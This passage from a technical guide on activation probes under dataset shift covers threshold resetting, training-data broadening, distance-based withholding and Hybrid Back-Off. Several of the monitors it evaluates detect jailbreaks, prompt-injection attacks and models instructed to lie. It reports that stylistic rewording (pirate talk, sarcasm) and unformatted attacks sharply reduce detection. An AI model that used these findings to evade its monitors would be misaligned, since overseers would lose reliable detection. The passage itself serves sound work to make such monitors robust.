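Many thresholds will need resetting when the splits differ. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on a curated set of harmless prompts, then measured false alarms on real users' messages. The false-alarm rate exceeded its target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds transferred more reliably, though still imperfectly, between two sets of real conversations. Calibrated probabilities can also fail to transfer. Sadhu and colleagues calibrated one of their detectors to give probabilities, and its average calibration error rose from 0.023 within a regulatory domain to 0.156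 across domains.

The number of labels needed to reset the threshold depends on the false-alarm rate the team wants to guarantee. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent negatives. If the threshold is set at the highest of the 59 scores, it is too low only if every score falls below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%. A 1% limit requires 299 negatives at the same confidence. Neither calculation estimates how many positives the probe will catch.

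The threshold for a rare-event monitor can be set without labels. Kale and Vishwanath set a threshold to flag 1% of a new application's ordinary traffic. Using this threshold instead of one from the training applications raised the median share of successful attacks that the standard probe caught in new applications from 80% to 87%, but lowered it from 82% to 74% for their improved probe. This approach is riskier for a correctness probe, whose scores also rise when the model answers more questions correctly.

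Labels from the original (source) dataset add little once there are enough from the new (target) one. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds for withholding doubtful answers after a change of dataset. Pooling source and target labels worked better than using source labels alone, but no better than using the same number of target labels alone. When the change was from NQ to TriviaQA, every method withheld every answer. The uncertainty score was probably too weak for the error limit, since even the threshold set from TriviaQA labels alone failed. The paper instead attributes the failure to incompatible datasets.

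### Reweighting or broadening the training data

If AUROC has fallen but a target-trained probe does well, the source probe needs different training data. Importance weighting takes less work and repairs some covariate shifts, but it can leave a very small effective sample size. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, under covariate shift and certain other conditions, computing the weights from a compressed representation gives a lower expected error on the target once there is enough data.

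Broadening the training data means adding examples that vary in features the probe should ignore. Kumar tested this on probes that detect whether a system prompt has told the model to lie. The original probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on plain text. When Kumar told the model to write in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk or sarcasm, average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four.

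| Average AUROC on the four unseen styles | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The paper describes this as a recovery from the collapse to 0.485, but most of the recovery comes from a change of layer. Kumar measured the collapse at layer 27 and ran the new experiment at layer 34, where the probe trained on plain text already scored 0.921. Adding styles raised the score by about 0.06, which is still useful because the probe had never seen the test styles.

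Adding styles may have made the probe more robust at detecting the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered truthfully despite its instructions, and the original probe scored these examples as highly as real lies.

Kale and Vishwanath chose their additions to target the shortcuts they had found. They added every moment from attack-free runs, which include the clean twins, together with harmless notices in the attack's formatting and attacks without formatting. These are medians over six models:

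| Measure | Standard probe, familiar applications | New training data, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New training data, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Unformatted attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

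The added examples had to match the shortcut to remove most of the false alarms. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes removed most false alarms on look-alikes but left many twins flagged.

In new applications, the probe flagged few harmless items but missed many unformatted attacks at the default threshold. Its scores were lower overall, so part of the fix is again a new threshold. A word-count classifier trained on the same data distinguished attacks from their twins at least as well as the probe. But with a threshold set on the training applications, it caught only 38% of successful attacks in new ones, while the probe caught 82%.

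### Withholding the answer

A team that cannot retrain the probe can withhold its answer on questions far from the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system for detecting new kinds of harmful prompt, has a suitable rule. It averages a prompt's activations over tokens at the second-to-last layer, computes the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the mean of each training class, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. *TrustMix* (2026) found that averaging distances over intermediate layers detected unfamiliar inputs better than using the last layer alone.

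Withholding answers suits a covariate shift that brings in some questions unlike any the probe trained on. It works badly when the shift lies in directions the probe ignores. Suppose the team sets the threshold to withhold answers to 5% of source questions. In Case A, where every activation moves by five standard deviations along an axis the probe ignores, the rule would withhold more than 99% of answers, although the probe is as accurate as before. In Case D, where the labels swap and the activations stay the same, it would withhold 5% of answers, and about 84% of the rest would be wrong.

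The team can check the rule on its labelled sample by comparing the probe's accuracy on near and far questions. If accuracy is the same on both, withholding reduces the number of answers without improving their accuracy.

### Hybrid Back-Off

A system that would otherwise withhold an answer can fall back on a score that needs no training. Stacey and colleagues designed Hybrid Back-Off to shift gradually from their middle-layer probe to the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

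1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the new answer's activations from the training data, and find its rank r when added to the N training distances. Let R = r/(N + 1), so that R is near 0 for the most typical answers and 1 for the most distant.
2. Give the answer probability a weight of R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The probe gets whatever weight remains.
3. Convert both uncertainty scores to ranks within the test set, so that they are on the same scale, and take the weighted average.

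An answer with R = 0.2 gets 0.7 of its score from the answer probability and 0.3 from the probe. The probe's weight never exceeds half, and it is zero for answers further out than the median training example. So even without a shift, the answer probability alone would determine the score for about half or more of the answers.

These are the results on short answers, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

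| Model and method | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Three larger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| Llama, answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama, Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Gemma, answer probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, Hybrid Back-Off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The hybrid improves on the probe by a large margin but on the answer probability by at most 0.09, and on Gemma it did slightly worse than the answer probability in the second setting. Under the larger shifts, it matches the answer probability because it no longer uses the probe, so its main benefit is protection against a bad probe.

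That protection depends on a good fallback. On long answers, where the answer probability is no better than chance, Hybrid Back-Off scored 0.20 on Llama without a shift, and the probe scored 0.32. On Gemma, they scored 0.03 and 0.32. Stacey and colleagues designed Hybrid Back-Off for short answers and say that it does not generalise to long ones. A team should therefore score the fallback on its labelled target sample before relying on it.

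The method also needs the whole test set to rank the scores, so as it stands it cannot work in a system that judges answers one at a time. The obvious substitute would be to rank each new answer against a stored set of earlier ones.

### Combining the diagnostic with the labels

In the table, "poor" means clearly worse than on fresh source questions, allowing for the uncertainty of a small sample.

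| Diagnostic outcome | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No shift found, target not yet labelled | The questions may come from the same source. The test may also have too few questions, or the labels may have changed while the activations did not. | Look for near-copies between splits, then label at least 50 random target questions before relying on the probe. |
| Shift found, good labelled performance | The shift lies mostly in directions that the probe ignores, or the probe and the target share a surface cue. | Keep the probe and check its threshold. Compare it with text-only baselines and test it on matched pairs or misleading wording. |
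| Shift found, poor labelled performance | If AUROC is still good, the scores have moved relative to the threshold. If AUROC is poor, the probe has the wrong direction or the activations lack the signal. | Reset the threshold in the first case. In the second, train a probe on the target: if it does well, broaden the training data; if not, check the labels and try other layers, or use a baseline that works on the labelled sample. |
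| No shift found, poor labelled performance | The relation between activation and label has changed, the labels follow a different standard, or leakage made the probe look better than it was. | Score the probe on fresh source questions and check how both sets were graded. If the source score holds up, retrain with target labels. Withholding by distance will not help. |
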